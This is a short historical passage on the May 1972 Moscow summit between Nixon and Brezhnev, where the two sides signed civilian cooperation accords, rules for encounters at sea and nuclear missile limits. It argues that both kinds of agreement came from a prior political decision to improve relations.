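Washington and Moscow also reached both civilian and military agreements at their May 1972 summit. In a single week they agreed to cooperate on the environment, medicine, space and science, signed rules for encounters at sea, and limited their nuclear missiles. The scientific agreements were too new to have produced the trust behind the missile limits. President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had decided they wanted better relations, and their officials had prepared both kinds of agreement.
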